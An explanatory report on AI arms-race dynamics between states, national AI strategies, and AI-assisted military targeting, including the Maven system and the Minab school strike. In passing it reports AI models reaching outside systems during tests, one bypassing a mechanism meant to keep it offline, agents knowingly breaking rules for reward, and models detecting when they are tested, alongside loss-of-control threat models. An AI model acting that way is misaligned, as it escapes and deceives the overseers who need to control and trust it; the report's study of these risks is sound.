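# How States Use Powerful AI in Conflicting Ways, and the Risk of an Arms Race Between Them

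## Why the same AI can set states against each other

In an AI arms race, rival states build up their AI partly in response to each other. The term comes from contests over weapons, such as those between Britain and Germany over battleships before 1914 and between the United States and the Soviet Union over bombers and missiles during the Cold War. A battleship is built for war, but an AI system that helps a general plan a strike may also help a hospital analyse a drug trial. States disagree about which of these uses are acceptable, and they often cannot tell why a rival is building powerful AI.

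### Frontier models and who holds them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large language models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model. It first learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, code and images, and then receives rewards for completing tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a physics problem. This takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

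Developers can build one model for many jobs. Predicting varied training material draws on grammar, chemistry, programming and some grasp of how people reason, and the same parameters hold all of it. The user's request determines which skills the model uses. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, gives equal weight in its main index to office work, coding, science and general questions, and runs every test on each model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and planning a robot's actions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

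The same AI skill can serve opposing purposes. A model that finds a flaw in a network's software helps the owner repair it and helps an intruder break in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

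As of early December 2026, three US companies offer the strongest publicly available models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third on 18 November. The order changes quickly. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model was well behind.

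China's best models follow some months later, and many of them are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Moonshot AI offers the 2.8 trillion parameters of *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* for download, with the few lines of code needed to start it. On 3 December it was the strongest open-weight model in the world, and a US company's public model had reached the same level 93 days earlier, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Other measures give different gaps. A US government test in April put an older Chinese model about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

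Washington can order an American company to cut off a foreign customer, but neither Beijing nor Moonshot can take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Three ways in which national uses conflict

The most obvious conflict arises when one state uses a model in a way that harms another, or could. Cyberattack is the usual example. NIST, the US standards agency, tested how far Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, could get through the steps of turning a software flaw into a working attack. It scored 32%, ahead of the open-weight model that had been the most capable in June. American officials see such a model as a risk both in a rival's hands and inside their own country's systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report in which the chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers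 kept buying after an official warning because it was cheap and it worked. One annex concerns the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. NIST's score is evidence of what Kimi K3 can do for anyone who runs it, but it is not evidence that the Chinese state has used the model in an attack.

A different conflict arises when two states want incompatible behaviour from the same model. Researchers asked one of DeepSeek's models about detention camps for Uyghurs in China, and it answered that there was no evidence of them. A second model, derived from DeepSeek's, answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities" (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). The first answer complies with Chinese censorship but counts as a defect in the United States, where NIST marks models down for repeating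 what it regards as misleading Communist Party narratives. NIST found four times as many of these narratives in DeepSeek's models as in American ones. Developers can partly avoid the conflict if a model answers differently in different languages. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This works only as long as each state cares about what a different group of readers sees.

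The final kind of conflict can arise without a hostile act or a shared model. If one state relaxes its limits on AI, others may fear that keeping theirs will leave them behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. The administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win. This pressure comes from what officials believe about a rival, so it works the same way whether or not the rival has relaxed its limits.

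### The security dilemma

Much of this results from what international-relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, and the other responds in kind.

Two states, A and B, can enter an arms race even if neither wants to attack the other. Suppose A builds a powerful AI system to defend its networks. B sees the system, or hears rumours of it, but cannot tell what A intends. No higher authority would rescue B if it wrongly assumed that A was peaceful, so B's planners allow for the possibility that A is hostile and build their own system. A knows that its own programme was defensive, so it reads B's response as hostility and builds more. Both states end up poorer and no safer, though neither acted foolishly given what it could see.

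The spiral gets worse when defensive and offensive capabilities look alike, as Vaynman and Volpe argue they do with AI. It also gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because waiting is then dangerous. Whether AI favours the attacker is disputed, and the answer may differ between, say, biological weapons and computer networks.

The spread of cheap Chinese models illustrates the dilemma, because it can look like a threat to Americans and a way to escape American control to Chinese observers. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, called China's advanced AI "a serious and growing threat", partly because Chinese developers give their models away or price them to undercut American ones. It called for the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng translated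 the report, with a preface that appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The preface described American control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon that Washington had already used against Russia, and the spread of Chinese technology as a way out of that monopoly. It described the talk of security threats as lobbying to suppress China. Neither the think tank nor the journal speaks for its government, though, and a state that meant harm would also describe its programme as defensive.

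### Prisoner's dilemma or trust problem

Whether two such states would race even if both understood the spiral depends on how they rank the outcomes. Two simple games from game theory lead to opposite conclusions.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. In a trust problem, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it isn't sure.

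The table ranks the outcomes for one state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival's ranking is the mirror image.

| Game | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust problem | Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (left column, 4 against 3) or races (right column, 2 against 1). Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each. In the trust problem, a state does best by copying its rival, so either joint restraint or a race is stable once both states expect it.

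The trust problem and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a state prefers winning alone to joint restraint. That preference depends on the winner's advantage (how much better off the first state is than the second) and on how dangerous the winning system is to its owner. Rendall and colleagues lean towards the trust problem. They argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in averting a race, and that neither gains if the other loses control of its AI. But they also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival, which would put those officials in a prisoner's dilemma.

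The remedies also differ. Reliable verification, which lets each state check that the other is keeping an agreement, may be enough to solve a trust problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival is holding back has even more to gain by racing, so an agreement also needs penalties for leaving or rewards for staying. Leaders can also mistake one game for the other. If both sides prefer restraint but each believes the other wants to win, they will race, and each will see the other's racing as confirmation of its belief.

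### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A rival could pull ahead, the race could set off a war, or people could lose control of the AI.

Advocates of racing stress the danger of being overtaken. They fear that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should therefore get well ahead and then use part of its lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one state can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. The plan also assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would in fact use its lead for safety, though they find that the current administration shows little interest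 in doing so. Some analysts doubt that the United States would have much of a lead to use, since spies could soon copy the technology.

An AI arms race could lead to war in several ways. It would push states to automate military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals could each conclude that they would win a war. A state that expected its rival to pull decisively ahead might attack before that happened.

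The contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how likely that last step is. James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. Decoys, random movement and computers with no outside connection would frustrate the attacker, who could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Karl Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, uncertain period before the technology matures, and concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because it makes companies and states cut corners. Rendall and colleagues have their own doubts about preventive war, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction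 and both leading states have nuclear weapons.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions without their being able to stop it. The worry arises because developers train these systems with rewards that only roughly match what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 investigations of AI agents that knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward, and evidence that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them. A race makes the problem worse by taking time and money away from safety research and encouraging secrecy between people who would need to share findings, and the least cautious competitor may end up setting the level of risk for everyone.

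Nuclear weapons, like AI, threatened both sides with ruin, but warheads have no aims of their own, and a state that built thousands of them and avoided war stayed in control of them. A state that won the race to superintelligence could avoid war and still lose everything to the system it had built, as could countries that never took part in the race. Rivals therefore have a selfish reason to help each other with safety. The United States set a precedent when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

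Nobody knows how probable such a loss of control is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none. The incidents of 2026 are further evidence that current systems sometimes act against their instructions, but they don't show whether a far more capable system would do so in a way that left people unable to regain control.

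Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to reach superintelligence first. They see little sign of this in its public conduct, though public conduct cannot rule out a secret programme. They point out that the United States has loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a state in an all-out race. They fear that American talk of a race could draw China into one.

### Kinds of evidence

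The evidence on this subject varies widely in quality. Official documents show the goals governments want others to believe they have, and sometimes bind those governments to rules. Deployed systems are better evidence of what states do, but much of what outsiders know about them comes from journalists, leaks and companies trying to sell their products. Measurements of spending, chips and test scores can show that two countries are building up their AI capabilities at the same time, but they don't prove that either is responding to the other. Surveys show what experts and the public believe.

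Formal models show which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to restraint, but not whether those assumptions are true. In simulations, people or AI models play leaders in a crisis. Researchers can rerun these and change one thing at a time, but the players have nothing real to lose. Case reports describe events with real stakes, but each event happened only once. Arguments over who should hold the strongest systems depend partly on values, which measurement cannot settle. Past agreements show what terms rivals have managed to keep to, though most covered weapons that were far easier to count than AI systems.

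## Official documents: what governments say they want AI for

Governments set out their aims for AI in documents that vary widely in how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act is a law, so regulators can fine a company that breaks it. The American AI Action Plan is a strategy that directs civil servants, but a later president can drop it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge by companies and creates no legal duty. In China, the Communist Party's journals sometimes publish an idea before any ministry writes a rule about it, so foreign analysts read them closely.

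The table compares the main public documents of seven governments. The United Arab Emirates, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017, represents the Gulf.

| Government | Main purpose | Military use | Control of speech and data at home | Openness of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Win the AI race, for security and the economy | Adopt AI aggressively across the armed forces | Federal agencies must avoid models with ideological biases | Encourages open-weight models |
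| China | Spread AI through the economy and government by 2030 | Neither 2025 plan sets military aims; the Party's 2022 congress report calls for intelligent, unmanned combat forces | Public chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" | Promotes open-source AI at home and abroad |
| European Union | Trustworthy AI that respects health, safety and rights | Outside the AI Act; each member state decides | Strict data protection; bans on social scoring and some face recognition | Fewer paperwork duties for open models, except the most powerful |
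| United Kingdom | Growth, better public services and strong British AI firms | Wide adoption, with human involvement in weapons suited to the context | Online platforms must act against illegal content | No general rule |
| Russia | Welfare, national security and technological independence | National security is a stated goal, but most of the detail is civilian | Data on citizens must stay in Russia; the state can block websites | Encourages work on open-source AI libraries |
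| India | AI for development, in Indian languages | Separate defence bodies, outside the main AI programme | The state can order platforms to block content | Funds Indian models and shared datasets; no general rule |
| United Arab Emirates | Become a world leader in AI by 2031 | Not a priority sector in the strategy, though cybersecurity is | The law punishes online "rumours" | A state-funded institute publishes its models' weights |

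Of the main strategies, only the American one includes a detailed programme for the armed forces. The others deal mostly with growth and public services. China and Britain set out their military plans for AI in other documents, so a reader who compared only the main strategies would wrongly conclude that the United States alone had such plans.

### The American plan and the companies' pledge

The introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it a national security imperative for the United States to achieve and keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* highlighted the idea that winning the AI race matters as much for the economy as for security. The plan would cut regulation, build data centres and power stations, and sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and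 software. It also directs the Pentagon to arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Government scientists would test whether frontier models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and the government would fund research on how to control AI systems.

Later measures followed the same policy. The 2026 White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists a July 2025 order against federal use of ideologically biased models and a December 2025 order against a patchwork of state laws.

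By September 2026 a series of accidents had strained this approach. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of those three companies and of Google, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an outside auditor checks again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

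Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies had already adopted several of the measures, as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, so signing required little of them. Such measures had also failed before; OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The people involved disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, in the words of Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

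For relations between states, the accord's most important feature is its narrow scope. It deals with how companies control their models, and none of its four layers limits what a government may do with them.

The accord's name can also mislead. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) notes, so even a spam filter could count as super intelligence. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also found that the legal definitions are unchanged for now. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects'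 Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But researchers in both countries still use the term in its older, narrower sense, so an American promise about "super intelligence" could mean much more to a foreign reader than to the official who drafted it.

### China's plans and the Qiushi article

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which is mainly about using AI rather than inventing it. The policy targets adoption rates for AI devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in settings from factories to hospitals. Its section on government includes AI that identifies information online and deals with risks in real time. Under China's censorship rules, this can also mean faster policing of speech.

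China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is written for a foreign audience. The government released it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan presents AI as a public good for all countries, gives the United Nations the central role in governing it, and offers to help poorer countries build their own AI.

Neither plan describes a race to superintelligence. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that several experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AI as capable as people is on its way. Thompson explains that this matters so much in Washington because people in American AI often argue that the United States can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Thompson found that many of them also admit they are not experts on China.

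In mid-November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), warned of an "intelligence explosion", which usually means AI systems rapidly building better AI systems. It said AI might then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a blog post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects widely differing reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A more cautious reading is that the article gives the journal's own view, marks no change of policy, and does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve runaway self-improvement.

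The cautious reading fits the evidence better, though the article still matters. China's cybersecurity standards committee had already listed AI escaping human control among future risks in a September 2024 framework, but the 2026 warning appeared in a higher-ranking publication. An article in *Qiushi* makes it safer for officials to raise the subject, but it does not oblige a company such as Zhipu, which wants its next model to be "fully self-training", to do anything. The same warning in a State Council document, or a rule requiring developers to test for loss of control, would be much better evidence of policy.

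In April 2026, *Qiushi* also published an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that listed six kinds of threat to China, including the technology contest between great powers. Chen wrote that the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare (translated by Trivium China, 2026). China's leaders may well fear both their rivals' AI and losing control of their own.

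### The European Union's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed of these texts, but Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. It exists mainly because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, which left the EU little power to include these systems. The Act's preamble describes international law as the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

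The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". If a defence ministry adapts a general-purpose model to choose artillery targets and uses it for nothing else, the Act does not govern that system. If the army then lends it to the police to search for suspects, even for a week, the police must comply with the Act. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and armies must follow the Act, but an army using the system for defence need not.

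Frontier models are general tools, so selling them to a military does not exempt most of their developers from the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties can make a model used in a weapon safer, but they do not regulate who may fire the weapon.

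The exclusion also affects surveillance. The Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except in a few cases, such as a search for a kidnapping victim. The ban does not cover an intelligence service that uses the same cameras and software purely for national security, though human-rights law and its own country's laws still apply. During the Act's negotiation, civil-liberties groups objected that governments could stretch "national security" to cover protesters or migrants. The Act does not define the term, so national governments and the courts will have to decide what it covers.

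### Sovereignty for countries without a frontier lab

Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates cannot expect to outspend the United States or China, and their strategies largely aim to avoid dependence. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker" and to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030. In 2024, India approved about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.2 billion) for shared chips, datasets and home-grown models. The Emirates' strategy begins with building the country's reputation as a destination for AI.

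At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation promoted "sovereign AI technologies" for allies and rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that runs American models on American chips in its own data centre can keep its data at home, but it still depends on the United States for new chips and models.

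Russia's AI strategy dates from 2019. Vladimir Putin approved a revised version in 2024, a few months after complaining that Western AI models ignored or "cancelled" Russian culture. American officials make much the same complaint about Chinese models, and both governments respond by supporting their own.

### Where one system or one rule cannot satisfy both

The clearest conflict is over speech, where no model that behaves the same everywhere can meet both Chinese and American requirements. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services for the Chinese public to uphold core socialist values and avoid content that undermines state power or national unity. The American order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully and to put historical accuracy first. If a user asks how many people the Chinese army killed around Tiananmen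 Square in 1989, an accurate answer would probably break the Chinese rule as regulators apply it. A false answer would fail the American test, and so would a refusal, because the American plan also has government scientists check Chinese models for censorship.

A developer can still sell two versions of a model, because the Chinese rules cover only services for the public in China and the American order covers only federal purchases. The conflict becomes serious when a third country must choose which version its schools or ministries will use.

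The two governments have incompatible positions on international AI rules. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and has proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. The United States rejects global AI governance altogether. Neither would have to give up its position to make a narrow bilateral agreement, which may help explain why Trump and Xi Jinping talked about "joint guardrails" in November rather than a treaty.

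Some aims conflict because they are about rank. China's 2017 AI plan sets a goal of reaching a world-leading level by 2030, which two countries could both do, but only one country can have the "unchallenged" dominance that American officials seek. If they mean "unchallenged" literally, a strong Chinese AI industry would count as an American failure even if it were peaceful.

American policy also conflicts with itself. The Action Plan encourages companies to publish open-weight models, while the accord has them monitor frontier models during deployment. A company can't monitor a model that other people run on their own machines. It could do both by publishing only its weaker models, but then the strongest open-weight models would probably still come from China.

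### Where the texts are closer than the speeches

Three days before the accord, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears about AI to "hoaxes". Asked about working with China, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet the accord he signed commits companies to watch for misuse and for models that break into other systems. China's governance plan also calls for risk assessment and safety testing. In December, Trump conceded that the technology might be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", as Giella reported.

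Neither the accord nor the *Qiushi* article proposes slowing AI development, even though the article discusses survival. Both governments also want to spread AI quickly at home and sell or give it away abroad, and both support open models. Officially, both want to keep developing AI with safeguards, and they differ mainly over who should write them.

American and European rules are more similar than the two sides' arguments about regulation suggest. A developer that tests its models, reports incidents and protects its systems as the AI Act requires has already done much of what is asked for in the accord. Unlike the accord, the AI Act allows the EU to fine a company that stops taking these measures.

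All three powers also keep much of the state's own security work outside their published civilian rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American rules on federal agencies' use of AI exempt national security systems, and China's 2023 rules cover only services for the public. So a rival can learn least from published law about the uses most likely to frighten it.

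### Secret programmes, unfunded aims and foreign readers

If a government's public documents don't mention a project, that is only weak evidence that the project doesn't exist. The memorandum on AI and national security that the Biden administration published in October 2024, for example, has a classified annex. China publishes far less about its military than the United States does, so it could have a secret project to build superintelligence even though AI Plus doesn't mention superintelligence. Such a project would need a great deal of compute, though, which is harder to hide than a document.

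Many stated aims also lack money or a clear measure. The American plan provides no money beyond what Congress has approved. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, but it expected private companies to supply three quarters of that. AI Plus does not explain how to calculate its 70% target, so local officials will have some freedom to declare success. Russia's revised strategy aims for one exaflop of supercomputing (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, a level that a single American machine, Frontier, passed in 2022. India's budget is small, but the cabinet has approved the money, so it is better evidence of intent than a larger sum that depends on outside investment.

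Governments also write differently for different readers. In Shanghai, China described AI to foreigners as belonging to everyone, and a month later it gave its own ministries adoption targets. The United States offered allies AI sovereignty in New Delhi while promising voters AI dominance at home. Documents that set deadlines and duties for domestic officials are usually the better guide to what a government will do. *Qiushi* is harder to classify, because the Party writes it for its own members knowing that foreign governments translate it. A warning in it about human survival could be meant to reassure Washington as well as instruct officials in Beijing.

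## Deployed military systems: who decides to attack

Published law covers little of what armies do with AI, so outsiders rely on what officers tell reporters, what engineers find in wrecked drones, and what militaries request in public tenders. Much of this evidence concerns human control over force, the requirement that a person, not an AI system, decides to attack. Most governments say they meet this requirement, but a person can approve a strike even when an AI system has made most of the decision.

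### From sensor data to a strike

The best-documented targeting system is the American Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can go from raw data to an order to fire within one program. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains who has to approve a target. The process from data to order has five steps.

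1. Collection: drones, satellites, radars and intercepted messages feed a shared map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Detection: computer-vision models, which learn from labelled images, draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. Fixed sites such as naval bases usually come from a database that analysts have built up over years.
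3. Ranking: Maven orders the targets by importance and proposes a weapon for each, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. Human approval: analysts vet the target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it.
5. Attack: the user sends the order through the same program and watches the result through the same sensors.

Armies want such a system because they collect far more data than people can look at. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the most efficient targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.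 Exercises are easier than war, so the comparison probably makes the software look more effective than it is.

Large language models, added later, look for patterns across thousands of detections and let officers question the data in plain English. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, though neither figure measures accuracy.

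### How approval can become a formality

Human control is weakest at the approval step, because software can speed up everything before it, while people still read at the same pace. A simple formula gives the time available:

review time per target = number of reviewers × length of the window ÷ number of targets

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One desk staffed around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each target. Twenty desks, roughly the size of the team in the exercises, could have spent about 29 minutes on each by dividing the targets among them.

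The table repeats the calculation for other workloads. The figure of 900 in 12 hours comes from NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, as does an American military slogan about making a thousand friend-or-foe decisions in an hour. The 48-hour window comes from *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that reviewers look over planned targets one or two days ahead.

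| Workload | One desk | Twenty desks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 48 hours | 2.9 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 900 strikes in 12 hours | 48 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in 1 hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets, so these figures only show what was possible. Many of the first day's targets had also been on lists for years, which gave analysts earlier chances to check them. Half an hour is enough to compare two satellite photographs. But the people at the twenty desks can't all be commanders. One officer personally approving every target would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. Commanders would have to delegate, or approve targets in batches based on recommendations from their subordinates and software.

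More time helps only if the reviewer can check the target against independent information. A lawyer who sees only a file drawn from an outdated database will judge the target lawful, however long the review takes. People also tend to trust a machine's quick, definite answer over the slower judgement of a sceptical colleague. GZERO Media raised this tendency, known as automation bias, in its coverage of the Iran war. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that people who hand their critical thinking to software "just become reliant on the software".

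### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. While officers planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Washington Post. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary drawing on Reuters, gives a later total of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

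Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. These statements can both be true, but that speed makes it harder to rely on his assurance about human decisions.

Accounts differ on how much of this work was done by Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplied for Maven and that the Pentagon was already trying to replace after a dispute with the company. Air Force Times reported that Claude helped to rank targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. But the New York Times reported in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, carried by the Oman Observer, that Claude "does not directly create targets", and Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents. If Air Force Times is right,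 the drafting of legal justifications matters most for human control, because a lawyer who receives a finished argument for a strike has to look for reasons to reject it and may not see the evidence that the draft left out.

A display of speed meant to overwhelm Iran also gave China a reason to want the same speed. China's minister of state security has remarked on AI's role in the war.

### The strike on the Minab school

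On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, and video from the area showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has.

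The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up around it, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. Commercial satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the American target database, still listed the building as military.

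Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which relies largely on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some analysts noticed the site had changed, but the information never reached the main database. Officers are supposed to check old entries against recent imagery. Sources told CNN that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two of those sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

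The role of AI is harder to establish. In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame and that AI would probably not have made this error. His sources, including former military officials, said that the Pentagon mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Guard compound would have come from a list analysts had compiled over decades. Software that compares old and new images might have caught the change, but a reviewer had to request that check. Nobody has said whether a reviewer did.

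By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation described a chain of failures that included old intelligence, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported that month. The company's general position is that the militaries using its products make the targeting decisions.

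Both accounts trace the error to a database that people maintained, but they disagree about whether Maven passed it on. According to Just Security, software that takes in an old label without checking it can pass it on with a rank and coordinates attached, which makes it look freshly analysed. The September account relies on people who knew the inquiry's findings, so it deserves more weight on this point than the March one, but no outsider has been able to compare either with the document. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

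The Pentagon had still not released that report by 26 November, according to Newsweek. An outside officer had sent a first version to Central Command in April. Analysts almost always carry out an intelligence review after a notable strike, but they had not begun one by early July. One American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Other sources said that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassing assessment, like the one that contradicted Trump's claims about the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

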